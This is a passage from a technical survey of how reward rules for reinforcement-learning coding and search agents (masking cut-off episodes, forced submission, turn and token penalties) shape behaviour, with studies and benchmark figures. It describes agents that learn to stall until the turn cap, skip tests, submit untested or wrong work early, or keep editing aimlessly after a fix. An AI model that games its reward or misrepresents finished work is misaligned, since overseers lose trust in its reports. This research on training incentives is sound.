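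The update can encourage stalling indirectly, even though it never reinforces a masked episode. The probabilities of all possible next actions add up to 1, so when the update makes submission less likely in a doubtful situation, it makes the alternatives more likely. The usual alternative is another round of tests.

Some reluctance to submit is useful. Golubev and colleagues point out that rewarding only success encourages an agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when it is probably wrong, and that agents in real use need to recognise when to abstain. Masking discourages weak submissions, but only by teaching the agent to keep working until the limit. With a separate action for giving up, the agent could stop before the limit, and users would know that it had no solution.

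Another weakness of mask-and-drop is that it improves the success rate among submissions without accounting for how many attempts end in a submission. It favours an agent that submits 20 percent of the time and passes the tests on 80 percent of its submissions over one that submits 90 percent of the time and passes on half. The first agent solves only 16 percent of its tasks, while the second solves 45 percent.

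*EasyPPO* (2026) derives the same result for PPO and reports it in experiments. Without masking, reward collapsed repeatedly. When the researchers left cut-off responses out of the updates to both the model and the prediction network, the reward among finished responses rose, but the share of responses cut off approached 100 percent and the overall reward stayed low. They then masked only the model's update and let the prediction network learn from every response. This is the closest PPO counterpart to mask-and-keep, and it encourages the model to finish when finished responses earn more. But cut-offs still spiked and reward dropped, which the researchers take as evidence that training the prediction network on every response is not enough for stability.

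### What happened with single answers

Developers first used masking on models that write one long answer, usually to a mathematics problem, where the only limit is the number of tokens. *DAPO* (2025) introduced it as overlong filtering. By default, its training setup had given truncated answers a negative reward, which the paper argues punishes sound reasoning merely for its length. Masking those answers made training more stable and raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. The paper also proposes a penalty that grows gradually as an answer nears the limit.

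Later experiments found that the benefit of masking depends on the token limit. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), where the limit was raised in stages, masking stabilised training and improved performance at the shorter limits, but training worked better without it at 32K tokens. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of techniques for training reasoning models, reports large benefits at 8K tokens and much smaller ones at 20K, where models trained with masking also wrote longer answers than those trained without it.

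A likely reason is that a tight limit interrupts many answers that would have been correct, and punishing those is a mistake. With a generous limit, a larger share of the truncated answers would probably have failed anyway. In *rStar2-Agent*, masking brought no benefit and increased the share of overlong responses, many of which contained repeated passages. The researchers went back to negative rewards, which they found helped reduce repetition.

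Golubev and colleagues make the same argument about code repair. Discarding the long episodes in which their agent was stuck in a loop removes the examples that would teach it to avoid looping, so loops can become more frequent. They add that masking by a hand-made rule breaks the training method's assumption that the data are a fair sample of the model's current behaviour.

### DeepSWE's case for masking

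DeepSWE was the most prominent early use of masking in code repair. Its version, which Together AI calls compact filtering, masks every episode that reaches the maximum context length or number of turns, or runs past 20 minutes. The developers describe it as an extension of overlong filtering to agents, which can run out of turns or time as well as tokens.

*DeepSWE-Preview* describes a model that Agentica, a Berkeley project, developed with Together AI. They trained Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning it on examples of solved tasks. Over 200 updates, its score on their validation tasks rose from 23 to 42 percent. The same masking rule was one of seven changes to GRPO, so this gain can't show how much masking contributed.

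A comparison on the smaller Qwen3-14B is more informative. Together AI trained it with and without compact filtering and found that filtering prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. Their explanation is that, without filtering, training can reward patches that are correct by accident. An agent may fix the bug within ten turns without knowing it, then edit unrelated files. If the final code still passes the tests, a positive reward reinforces the aimless editing along with the fix, and the habit builds up over training. They argue that rewarding only deliberate submissions encourages the agent to test its work thoroughly so that it can submit with confidence.

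This explanation is an argument against forced submission at full reward. Under the zero-reward rule, a cut-off episode earns nothing even if its patch is correct, so masking has no accidental reward to remove. In the group of eight, forced submission at full reward would give the cut-off episode with the correct patch an advantage of +0.5, the same as a correct submission. The explanation makes sense only if Together AI's unfiltered run graded the code of cut-off episodes. The company's definition of the training reward fits this reading, since it requires the patch to pass the tests and doesn't mention submission. If the reading is right, the 14B comparison shows that masking worked better than full reward for unsubmitted patches, but not whether it works better than a reward of 0.

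Together AI also credits compact filtering with changing how the agent works. During training, the average response became shorter while the number of turns per episode increased, which the company interprets as less thinking at each turn and more reasoning spread across turns. But it shows these measurements only for a run with filtering, so reinforcement learning might have produced the same trend without it.

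### SWE-Master's case against it

Song and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *SWE-Master*. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 60,000 examples derived from stronger models' successful repairs. The fine-tuned model solved 57.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 bug-fixing tasks.

Song and colleagues graded the code left behind in the roughly 20 percent of early episodes that ended at a limit. The patch was correct in 24.3 percent of these cut-off episodes. They suggest that some agents hadn't submitted because they kept checking a finished repair, apparently for lack of confidence, and that others had written tests stricter than the task required and couldn't pass them.

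Together, the two percentages mean that about 5 percent of all episodes contained a correct but unsubmitted repair, and about 15 percent ended at a limit with a wrong one. Song and colleagues report that giving all these episodes zero reward failed to reinforce useful work, lowered the average training reward and eventually led to collapse.

One approach is forced submission. When an episode reaches the turn, token or time limit, the training software submits the current state of the repository and multiplies the reward by 0.5. A wrong patch earns 0 whoever submits it, but a correct patch earns 1 if the agent submits it and 0.5 if the software does, so the agent has a reason to submit good work before reaching a limit.

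The software still masks episodes in which the container holding the code fails to start or a server breaks down, because the agent's choices didn't cause those failures. There is less agreement on time limits. Song and colleagues treat a timeout as a used-up budget and grade the code, Together AI masks the episode, and Geng and colleagues mask episodes that hit turn or token limits but not those that time out because of infrastructure. An episode can time out because the agent launched a needlessly long simulation or because the machine was slow, and the right treatment depends on which is more common.

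Song and colleagues compared their forced-submission rule with DeepSWE's masking, starting both runs from the same fine-tuned model. The reward fell steadily under masking until training collapsed. With forced submission, the reward rose and the episodes became longer, which slowed training slightly. The final 32-billion-parameter model solved 61.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, up from 57.8 percent. A 4-billion-parameter version improved from 27.6 to 33.4 percent.

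In this comparison, forced submission both lets the agent learn from cut-off episodes and rewards the correct patches among them. The added reward is small. If 5 percent of episodes earn 0.5, the average reward rises by about 0.024 from its starting value of 0.35. The larger change may be that the 15 percent of episodes with wrong patches now count against the agent, whereas masking left them out of the update. A third run that included cut-off episodes in the update but gave none of them credit, with everything else equal, would separate these effects.

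The 32-billion-parameter model trained with forced submission still used most of its turns at evaluation. With a cap of 150, its episodes averaged 111 turns and clustered between 120 and 140. It ran commands and edited files more often than the fine-tuned model it started from, which tended to submit earlier. It also benefited more from a higher cap, and it stayed ahead of the fine-tuned model as the evaluation cap rose from 25 to 150 turns.

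Some of the extra turns were probably unnecessary. After further training on examples that used a better code navigation tool, the model averaged 92 turns and still solved 61.0 percent of the tasks. Song and colleagues caution that the drop in turns reflects the additional training as well as the tool.

### Runs that mask and keep

Two other projects from 2026 mask cut-off episodes but keep their rewards in the group average, and both report good results. Geng and colleagues adopted this rule after a run without masking failed. In that run, their 4-billion-parameter model earned 0 for episodes cut off by a limit, and its average reward rose from 0.34 to 0.57 before falling to 0.08. With masking, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.91.

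| | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes cut off | 29% → 39% | 29% → 2% |
| Turns per episode | 34.9 → 49.5 | 32.2 → 24.1 |
| Tokens per turn | 1,125 → 327 | 1,095 → 1,165 |

Geng and colleagues attribute the collapse to a feedback loop. Their update averages over tokens, so zero reward had its strongest effect on the longest episodes, which were often attempts at the hardest repairs. This pushed the model to write less, and its turns became much shorter. Each turn then accomplished less, and because the cap limited turns rather than tokens, more episodes reached it and received zero reward, which pushed the model to write even less.

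One argument for masking unfinished episodes is that reaching a limit gives no information about the quality of the work before it, so the update shouldn't discourage that work. An unfinished episode's reward of 0 can still serve as a comparison for the other attempts. In the runs that used masking, finished episodes earned more and a growing share of episodes finished. After 30 updates, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.36 to 0.86 for a plasma simulation and from 0.29 to 0.57 for a model of ocean chemistry.

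The results come from small test sets (14 and 21 tasks), and the agents received hints naming the file and line of each defect. The runs with and without masking also started from different average rewards, and there is no estimate of how much results would vary across repeated runs. Still, a fall from 0.57 to 0.08 is large, and the changes in turn length fit the proposed mechanism.

In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching the web and reading pages, with at most eight turns. Between 10 and 15 percent of episodes reached the turn or token limit without an answer. Each of these counts as a reward of −0.2 in the group average, but the update leaves out its tokens. An episode with a malformed tool call also gets −0.2, but in that case the update makes its tokens less likely. The distinction is sensible because a malformed call is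 clearly the agent's error, while an unfinished search may have been going well.

When Zeng and colleagues instead treated unfinished episodes as ordinary negative examples, scores fell by 1 to 4 percentage points on all four groups of test questions they reported. They interpret this as a loss of training stability. The differences are modest and may be partly due to chance.

Counting a masked episode as −0.2 instead of 0 raises the advantage of finished episodes. In the group of eight, the average would fall from 0.375 to 0.325, and a wrong submission would have an advantage of −0.325 instead of −0.375. If no attempt succeeded, wrong answers would have a positive advantage, as they do under a cut-off penalty. Such groups are probably less common in question answering than in code repair, because Zeng and colleagues give partial credit to answers that overlap with the correct one.

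*Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also masks episodes that exceed the turn or length limit or end without an answer. The paper's stated reasons are that such episodes destabilised training and that negative rewards would discourage the model from exploring over many turns.

### Why masking helped in some runs and failed in another

The four comparisons with agents tested masking against different alternatives:

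| Study | Fine-tuned on examples first | Cut off early in training | Masking compared with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI (14B model) | No | – | Probably full reward for correct patches | Masking prevented or delayed collapse |
| Song and colleagues | Yes | About 20% | Half reward for correct patches | Masking collapsed |
| Geng and colleagues | No | About 29% | Zero reward | Zero reward collapsed |
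| Zeng and colleagues | Yes | 10–15% | Negative examples | Masking scored 1–4 points higher |

Part of the conflict arises because the studies compared masking with different alternatives. Masking can be better than zero reward and worse than half reward for correct patches, and no result in the table contradicts that order. This doesn't explain why masking led to collapse in Song and colleagues' run and to steady improvement elsewhere. None of the studies tested the possible reasons separately, so the following explanations are inferences.

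Song and colleagues point to the starting model and the data. DeepSWE started without fine-tuning and trained on R2E-Gym, a relatively easy collection of tasks, while Song and colleagues' model had already learned from long examples on a more varied mix. Together AI's results offer some support. Reinforcement learning that started from four models fine-tuned on examples from Claude hadn't improved performance after 100 updates. Training on two other task collections, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, also brought little improvement, often because every attempt at a task failed. But these experiments changed the models and data without testing whether masking was responsible. Masking worked for Zeng and colleagues, who also began with a fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning alone can't be the cause, at least in short search tasks.

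The share of cut-off episodes doesn't explain the difference by itself, since masking worked with shares both higher and lower than Song and colleagues', but it may matter in combination with the success rate. Under mask-and-keep, the push towards submission is the success rate among submissions multiplied by the share of episodes cut off. In Geng and colleagues' plasma run, the average reward for finished episodes was initially 0.68 and limits stopped 39.5 percent of episodes, so the push was about 0.27. In their ocean-chemistry run, it was about 0.19. The share cut off fell from 40 to 7 percent in the plasma run, but only from 34 to 24 percent in the ocean-chemistry run.

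Song and colleagues' initial reward of 0.35, with 20 percent of episodes cut off, implies a push of only about 0.08 under mask-and-keep. Forced submission at half reward would have made it about 0.29. These estimates are rough because the algorithm computes advantages within each group and the averages hide differences between tasks. They also assume that the masked run kept cut-off episodes in the average, which fits Song and colleagues' description of DeepSWE's rule as zero reward plus masking. If the run left those episodes out of the average, the push would have been zero.

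Zero reward favours submission more strongly than mask-and-keep does, yet under zero reward Geng and colleagues' agent shortened its turns and cut-offs increased. The measure shows which outcomes the update favours, but it doesn't predict which of the model's habits will change.

The content of the cut-off episodes may matter more than their number. Geng and colleagues capped episodes at 50 turns when the average already exceeded 30, so many of the cut-off agents may have been making progress. Masking kept those episodes from being penalized. Song and colleagues set the cap at 150 turns, while most of the stronger models' successful repairs had taken 20 to 60. Agents that ran out of turns or tokens there were more likely to be repeating tests. Masking removed the training signal against this habit, so an agent with a doubtful patch could avoid a negative advantage by continuing to test. Similarly,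 in the experiments with single answers, masking was most useful under tight limits.

This also explains the two descriptions of testing. Masking discourages an agent from submitting a patch that is likely to be wrong. The agent therefore has a reason to test until its doubts are resolved and then submit, which is the rigorous behaviour Together AI describes. If the tests never resolve those doubts, it has a reason to keep testing until it runs out of turns, as Song and colleagues' agents did early in training.

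## Penalties for turns and time before the cap is reached

With only a turn cap, an agent has little reason to save turns until few are left. Some developers explicitly penalize long episodes by subtracting from their reward. The shape of the penalty determines which turns reduce the reward, and whether they start to do so while the agent still has most of its turns left.

### A price that starts at a threshold

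Golubev and colleagues adapted their penalty from DAPO, which lowers the reward for a single answer as its token count nears the limit, but they count turns instead of tokens. There is no penalty until the number of turns in the episode, n, reaches a threshold L. From L to the turn cap T, they add (L − n)/(T − L) to the reward, a term that falls from 0 at L to −1 at T. The penalty is the same whether or not the repair passes the tests.

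With illustrative values of L = 60 and T = 80, each turn past 60 costs 0.05:

| Turns in the episode | Reward if the tests pass | Reward if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 65 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 70 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 75 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 80 | 0 | −1 |

A success at turn 80 receives no more reward than a failure at turn 20. Past the threshold, one more turn of testing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of passing by at least 5 percentage points. An agent at turn 60 that has no working repair and expects to need ten more turns should continue only if its chance of success is above 50 percent. Without the penalty, any chance of success would justify continuing.

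Because the penalty depends on the episode's total length, early turns can also add to it. An extra turn of reading at turn 5 reduces the reward by 0.05 if the episode ends after turn 60, and has no penalty otherwise. If one episode in five runs past the threshold, the expected penalty for that extra turn is 0.01. The expected penalty is higher on hard tasks, where episodes run long and careful reading is probably most useful.

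The penalty can also favor setup. In the earlier repair example, six turns of setup raised the success rate of each two-turn attempt from 0.2 to 0.5. With a cap of 21 turns and no penalty, the plan with setup was ahead by 0.10. If each turn after a threshold of 11 reduces the reward by 0.1, the best expected reward is about 0.90 with setup and 0.67 without, and the lead grows to 0.22. A prepared agent is more likely to finish before the penalty starts. If it doesn't, another attempt has a 50 percent chance of success and reduces the reward by only 0.2. Without setup, the chance of success is just 20 percent, so another attempt has no expected gain. A threshold penalty mostly discourages late actions, such as repeated checks of a finished repair and new attempts with little chance of success.

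The training update can make the penalty stronger than it looks in the table. Golubev and colleagues divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group of ten. Suppose all ten attempts pass, nine of them before turn 60 and one at turn 62. The slow attempt gets a reward of 0.9 instead of 1, but its advantage is −3, and the others each have an advantage of +0.33. The slow attempt's advantage would still be −3 if it had ended at turn 79. Without the penalty, all ten advantages would be zero and the software would drop the group.

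When every attempt fails and some run past the threshold, the penalty reinforces the quicker failures, much as a cut-off penalty reinforces wrong submissions.

### The Nebius training run

Golubev and colleagues started with 21,336 repair tasks from about 3,400 Python projects and kept 7,249. They removed tasks with unclear descriptions, tasks whose reference repair changed more than seven files, and tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results over 50 trials. Before reinforcement learning, they ran the model ten times on each task and fine-tuned it on its 6,548 successful attempts, leaving out turns with badly formatted commands.

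Reinforcement learning then had two stages, with caps of 40 and 80 turns. If the threshold stayed at the same fraction of the cap, the penalty for each turn past it halved in the second stage. For example, a threshold at three quarters of the cap would mean a penalty of 0.1 per turn in the first stage and 0.05 in the second.

The table shows the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, averaged over ten runs. The SWE-rebench columns cover newer tasks that were not in the training set.

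| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.4% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 20.5% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After the 40-turn stage | 35.7% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After the 80-turn stage | 39.0% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

Most of the improvement came in the 40-turn stage, so a low cap and a penalty that began even before the cap was reached did not prevent a large gain. Both stages used the penalty, so its contribution is unclear.

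The benefit of the longer stage is less certain. It added 3.3 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, but the changes on the newer tasks are within the margin of error. The evaluation also gave the final model twice the context of the first-stage model. Besides changing the turn cap, Golubev and colleagues enlarged the training batches, tightened the clipping rule, and removed tasks that the agent had never solved or on which its success rate had reached two thirds. Removing the easy tasks probably also weakened the pressure for speed, because when nearly every attempt in a group passes, the attempts are compared mainly on length.

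### Steps in Kimi K3, a slope in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

Several developers now use penalties to train a single model to work at different levels of effort. *Kimi K3* (2026), the report on a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes reinforcement learning at multiple effort levels. Kimi's developer documentation lists three levels users can select: low, high and max.

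According to Lamb and colleagues, Moonshot trained a separate expert model for each level in agent tasks, using a step function in the reward, and then trained one model to imitate all the experts. A step function applies no penalty up to a limit and a fixed penalty beyond it. In the version that Lamb and colleagues adapted to compare reward shapes, any episode over the limit receives a reward of −1, even if the agent solved the task.

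For an agent that can track its usage, a limit of this kind works much like a lower cap. Setup carries no penalty if the whole job still fits under the limit, but the agent forfeits the reward if setup pushes the episode over. An agent that can't predict its usage exactly has a reason to leave a margin, so it may also skip a final test that would have fit. Once it has crossed the limit, further turns add no penalty, but it has no reward left to gain.

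*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a penalty that applies from the first reasoning token and counts reasoning tokens rather than turns. The system prompt states an effort level *b* between 1 and 100. For an episode with ℓ reasoning tokens, the penalty is k(b) × ℓ/L₀, up to a fixed maximum, where L₀ is a reference length. The coefficient k(b) shrinks exponentially as *b* rises, so the penalty per token is smaller at higher effort levels. The update compares attempts only with others at the same task and effort level, because otherwise low-effort attempts would be compared with attempts that were penalized much less per token.

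DeepSeek's researchers give a simplified argument for the exponential form. Suppose the next reasoning token raises the chance of solving a problem by a × exp(−ℓ/s), which shrinks as the reasoning length ℓ grows. It is best to stop when this gain has fallen to the penalty per token, k(b)/L₀. Because the gain and the penalty are both exponentials, the preferred length rises linearly with the effort level. The slope is steeper on problems with a large *s*, where further thinking stays useful for longer. The researchers present this as an approximation, partly because agent episodes differ in their number of turns.

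This penalty doesn't depend on the number of turns left, so an agent with 400 turns left is penalised as much for a paragraph of planning as one with four. Listing files or running a test adds to the penalty only through the reasoning the agent writes around it, so the penalty falls most heavily on written planning and debugging. It could favour many short turns over a few well-considered ones. A penalty per turn has the opposite weakness, since an agent can avoid it by thinking at length or combining several commands within one turn.

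*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the effort setting controls how much the finished agent explores and verifies in total across turns. Raising it from 25 to 100 increased the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a collection of command-line tasks, from 82.4 to 90.6 percent. On DeepSWE v1.1, a coding benchmark that shares its name with Together AI's agent, the score rose from 66.0 to 74.2 percent. Output grew about 2.5-fold. An effort of 60 to 80 achieved most of the gain with less than half the tokens of the highest setting, and the last step to 100 made agent episodes 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for little further improvement. Low effort therefore removes some work that would have solved tasks, while much of the work added at the highest setting is wasted. The effect also varies with the software that runs the agent. In tests with three such programs, more effort always made episodes longer, but scores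 sometimes levelled off or dipped.

Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes similar choices by other developers. Training for Inkling, an open-weight model, adjusts the per-token penalty to a stated effort level. DeepSeek V4, an earlier model, had a separate length penalty and context window for each effort mode.

### Charging only successful episodes

Under the Nebius penalty, a quick failure can score higher than a slow one. To avoid this, developers can apply the penalty only to episodes that succeed. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, gives each episode an allowance of N tokens written by the agent. A completed repair that passes the tests with n tokens earns 1 if n is within the allowance and 1 − α ln(n/N) beyond it, where α sets the strength of the penalty. Failed episodes receive no length penalty, so the agent has no reason to cut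 its exploration short to make a failure score higher.

Because the penalty is logarithmic, each further token adds less to it than the last. If α were 0.2, using twice the allowance would lower the reward by 0.14, and doubling the length again would lower it by another 0.14. A correct repair that a limit cuts off receives 0.5, so at this α, finishing would give a higher reward until an episode reached about 12 times its allowance.

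In *FrogNano*, the software uses the raw test results to discard groups in which every attempt passes, before it applies the penalty. The group with one slow success at turn 62, which produced an advantage of −3 under the Nebius rule, would therefore have no effect on training. Length matters only in groups with both successes and failures, where the penalty ranks the successes by length.

*One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains a search agent with a bonus for correct answers that is proportional to the unused share of its budget. A second factor scales the bonus by comparing the episode with the most economical correct attempt in the group. Every search reduces the bonus, starting with the first, even when the budget is ample. A search that turns a wrong answer into a right one is still worthwhile because accuracy has its own reward, but one that only confirms a correct answer lowers the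 total reward.

Even a small penalty per step can shorten episodes. *PolarZero* (2025) trains an agent that is not a language model to build matrices for error-correcting codes in episodes of at most 250 steps. Without a step penalty, its episodes averaged about 240 steps. A penalty of 0.1 per step reduced this to about 60, and a penalty of 1 had nearly the same effect. According to the paper, too high a penalty could lead the agent to use fewer steps instead of finding a better matrix. A coding agent can also always save turns by submitting immediately. If failure carries no penalty beyond the one for turns used, a high enough turn penalty makes immediate submission the best plan for any difficult task.

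The table lists what each form mainly discourages, and whether an agent far from any limit still pays.

| Penalty | Example | What it mainly discourages | Charges when turns are plentiful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising from a threshold to the cap | Golubev and colleagues | Late testing and further attempts | Only if the episode later passes the threshold |
| Step at a limit | *Kimi K3* | Setup that doesn't fit under the limit | No |
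| Linear in reasoning tokens | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Written planning and analysis | Yes, up to the maximum deduction |
| Logarithmic, successes only | *FrogNano* | Long checks of a working repair | Not within the free allowance |
| Bonus for unused budget, successes only | *One Policy, Any Budget* | Confirming an answer already found | Yes |
| Fixed cost per step | *PolarZero* | Every kind of preparation | Yes |

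### How slow actions lose out without a penalty

A turn that lists files takes a fraction of a second, while one that compiles a project or runs its full test suite can take many minutes. Each counts as one turn. But the way training systems collect episodes can penalize slow actions even when the reward doesn't depend on time.

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, observed this with a 3-billion-parameter model that writes programs for Kaggle data-science competitions. Each episode is a single action, a complete program that loads the data, trains a predictor and produces answers. Many workers run programs in parallel and send results to a central learner, which updates the model without waiting for every worker to finish. On one text-classification task, the programs' average running time fell sharply during training. The agent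 settled on a simple logistic regression that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs scored higher.

Yang and colleagues explain the collapse by counting samples. If the agent chooses a program with probability π and the program runs for Δt minutes, they estimate that about πT/Δt results arrive in T minutes. Suppose the agent is equally likely to choose a one-minute program with an advantage of 0.1 and a ten-minute program with an advantage of 0.3. Ten quick results arrive for every slow one, so the quick program contributes 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the update, more than three times the slow program's 0.3, despite its smaller advantage.

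Their correction multiplies each update by the action's running time. The contributions in the example become 1 and 3, the same ratio as the advantages. In practice, they divide each running time by the batch average so that long-running actions don't cause excessively large updates. They report that the agent then stopped favouring fast solutions and performed better over the long term.

With the full method, the text-classification score averaged 0.663 over three runs. Across 12 competitions, the trained model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger 2024 model used with an elaborate prompting system, by 22 percent on average. It had the best result among the models compared on eight of the 12. It did clearly worse on some others, such as matching phrases from patents, where it scored 0.527 against 0.805. The gains can't all be attributed to the correction, because the method also gave partial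 credit to programs that failed midway and prompted the agent to improve earlier solutions. The trained model's scores are also the best of 128 samples.

The counting argument doesn't apply to every training system. If a worker finishes each program before starting the next, then over a long period it returns fast and slow programs in the proportions in which the agent chose them. Fast programs are overrepresented mainly at the start, before any slow program has finished. This early imbalance may do lasting damage, since an agent that has stopped choosing slow programs no longer produces the results that would correct it. But once the imbalance has passed, if no slow results are lost, weighting by running time would bias the update towards slow actions.

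*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the same bias at the start of training. When episodes run in parallel, the short ones finish first and dominate the first batches. Its developers discard some of these early short episodes and limit how many episodes from each dataset run at once. They also mask tokens that a much older version of the model wrote. In an episode that spans several updates, the oldest tokens come from the opening turns, which in a coding task are usually exploration and setup. The mask can keep a long successful episode from reinforcing these actions, although it doesn't discourage them.

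Time limits cause a lasting bias against slow actions. Yang and colleagues note that slow actions often time out, and a good program that times out never receives the score it would have earned. If the system counts the timeout as a failure, weighting by duration discourages the action even more strongly. Waiting for every episode in a batch, as Golubev and colleagues do, removes the advantage of finishing first but not the effect of a time limit. The bias affects slow preparatory actions, such as building a project from source, running the complete test suite or training on the full dataset, however many turns the agent has left.

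Developers can also penalize time deliberately. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* includes experiments with teams of agents in which a lead agent delegates work to others, and the reward includes a penalty for delay. To calculate the delay, the software builds a graph of which events had to wait for which others and measures the longest chain. It converts tokens to time at fixed rates, which makes the penalty less sensitive to how busy the servers are, and adds the measured running time of tools. A ten-minute test suite therefore adds ten minutes to the delay if the lead agent waits for it, but adds nothing if a teammate runs it while longer work continues elsewhere.

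## Early submission, skipped tests and stalling

Turn caps and per-turn penalties give an agent a reason to save turns, while masking can give it a reason to use them up. To see how agents respond, researchers read the logs of finished episodes, which record every command, its output and how the episode ended.

### What to count in a log

An early submission is one that fails the hidden tests while the agent still has turns left. A total count of these doesn't distinguish stopping after 4 turns with nothing built from stopping after 90 with one case missing. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) can separate the two because it gives partial credit on long command-line tasks. It counts a run as a "false finish" if the agent ended it on its own with at least 0.75 of the credit but did not pass.

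A submission skips tests if the agent ran no relevant test after its last edit, though deciding which tests are relevant takes some judgement. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to changing software, labels the strongest check the agent ran: relevant tests, unrelated tests, a manual check, a build alone, or nothing. A separate label records why the agent stopped, which distinguishes an agent that saw a test fail and submitted anyway from one that never ran the test.

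Stalling means repeated or idle actions that bring the agent no closer to submitting. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts exact repeats, where the tool and its arguments are identical. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of distinct commands after the first error by the total number after it. This ratio averaged 0.49 in successful episodes and 0.18 in looping failures. Coarser measures can mislead. For example, an analysis in *SWE-smith* (2025) reduces commands to their basic type, so opening several different files in a row counts as repetition.

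None of these measures detects an agent that keeps checking a finished repair in new ways. To detect this, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the patch after every turn and later ran the official tests on each version. The termination lag is the number of turns between the first passing patch and the end of the episode.

### When a test is worth its turns

Suppose an agent has a patch that is correct with probability 0.6. Testing the patch takes three turns and always shows whether it is correct. If it is wrong, a repair takes five turns and works half the time. Submitting takes one turn.

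Submitting at once succeeds with probability 0.6. With at least nine turns left, the agent can test, repair a failing patch and submit, which raises its chance of success to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Seventeen turns allow a second test and repair, which raise it to 0.9. With four to eight turns left, the agent can test and submit but not repair, so testing doesn't raise its chance of success. With three or fewer, testing leaves no turn for submission, and the agent gets no reward under the zero-reward rule.

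With a penalty of 0.05 per turn, the agent does better to skip the test even when it has plenty of turns. Testing takes three turns, plus five more in the 40 percent of cases where the patch fails, for an average of five. The penalty for those turns is 0.25, which exceeds the 0.2 gain from testing. The break-even penalty is 0.04 per turn. At 0.05, testing is worthwhile only if the patch has less than a 40 percent chance of being right.

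Overconfidence also leads agents to skip tests. An agent that wrongly puts its chance of success at 0.9 expects testing to gain only 0.05 and to take 3.5 turns on average, so it skips the test at any penalty above about 0.014 per turn. Its log looks like that of a well-calibrated agent under a heavier penalty.

Once a patch has passed a test, rerunning the test gains nothing, but without a penalty for extra turns the agent has little reason to stop until it nears the cap.

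If a log shows that an agent submitted untested work with five turns left, the turn cap may be the reason. The cap can't directly explain the same behavior with 50 turns left, unless the agent learned to skip tests under a lower cap or doesn't know how many turns it has.

### How often agents test

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined six models from late 2025 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agents used a plain command line, and their prompt included a brief recommendation to test edge cases.

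| Model | Tasks where it wrote a test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

The middle column counts only new Python files with test-like names. It leaves out runs of the project's existing tests and quick checks typed into the command line, so the 2.4 percent figure may greatly understate how often GPT-5.2 tests.

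The researchers then reran four of the models with prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files. The agents started or stopped writing them as asked on 37 to 93 percent of tasks, depending on the model. The number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In the worked example's terms, either these tests rarely exposed a wrong patch or the agents rarely managed to fix one.

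*CodeMidas* (2026), a report on training coding agents, compares attempts at the same task by the same version of the model and finds that those in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often (95 percent interval 1.8 to 6.6). This is a correlation, and an attempt that is going well may be more likely to reach the testing stage.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026) shows how much such comparisons can depend on the mix of tasks and models. Its agents try to make applications run faster, and in 61 of 480 runs they used no detectable timing commands. Only 11.5 percent of those runs produced a correct program at least 1.25 times as fast, compared with 37.1 percent of runs with timing commands. After adjustment for task and model, the difference in reward between the two groups was 4.4 points, with an interval from −4.0 to 12.8.

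Tasks also affect how often agents check their work at the end. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) compared four command-line benchmarks. On three of them, 23.8 to 36.6 percent of runs contained some verification near the end, and on the fourth, BashArena, 66.2 percent did.

### Stopping too soon, stopping too late

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* gave 17 models 90 minutes for each of 46 tasks. Of the 660 unresolved runs, 518 ran out of time, 124 ended because the agent stopped, and the rest failed for technical reasons. Only 14 of the 124 were false finishes. Seven models stopped on the same task with between 0.80 and 0.87 of the credit and about 20 minutes left. Other agents gave up much earlier, and the runs that Kimi K2.6 ended itself had earned an average of 0.11. Most runs that timed out were also far from done, with average credit between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model.

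*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports an extreme case. Qwen3.7-Max had to take a research task from hypothesis to experiment. It wrote the hypothesis and a message that it was ready for its next instruction, then stopped after four turns, well short of any cap, without writing any code. The model behaved as if a person would reply, which suggests a habit from chat.

On ordinary bug repair, agents have a stronger tendency to continue after the work is done. The table gives medians from Cim and colleagues for SWE-bench Verified, and its last two columns cover solved tasks.

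| Model | Turn cap | First correct patch at turn | Turns after it | Share of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 100 | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 250 | 38 | 57 | 60% |
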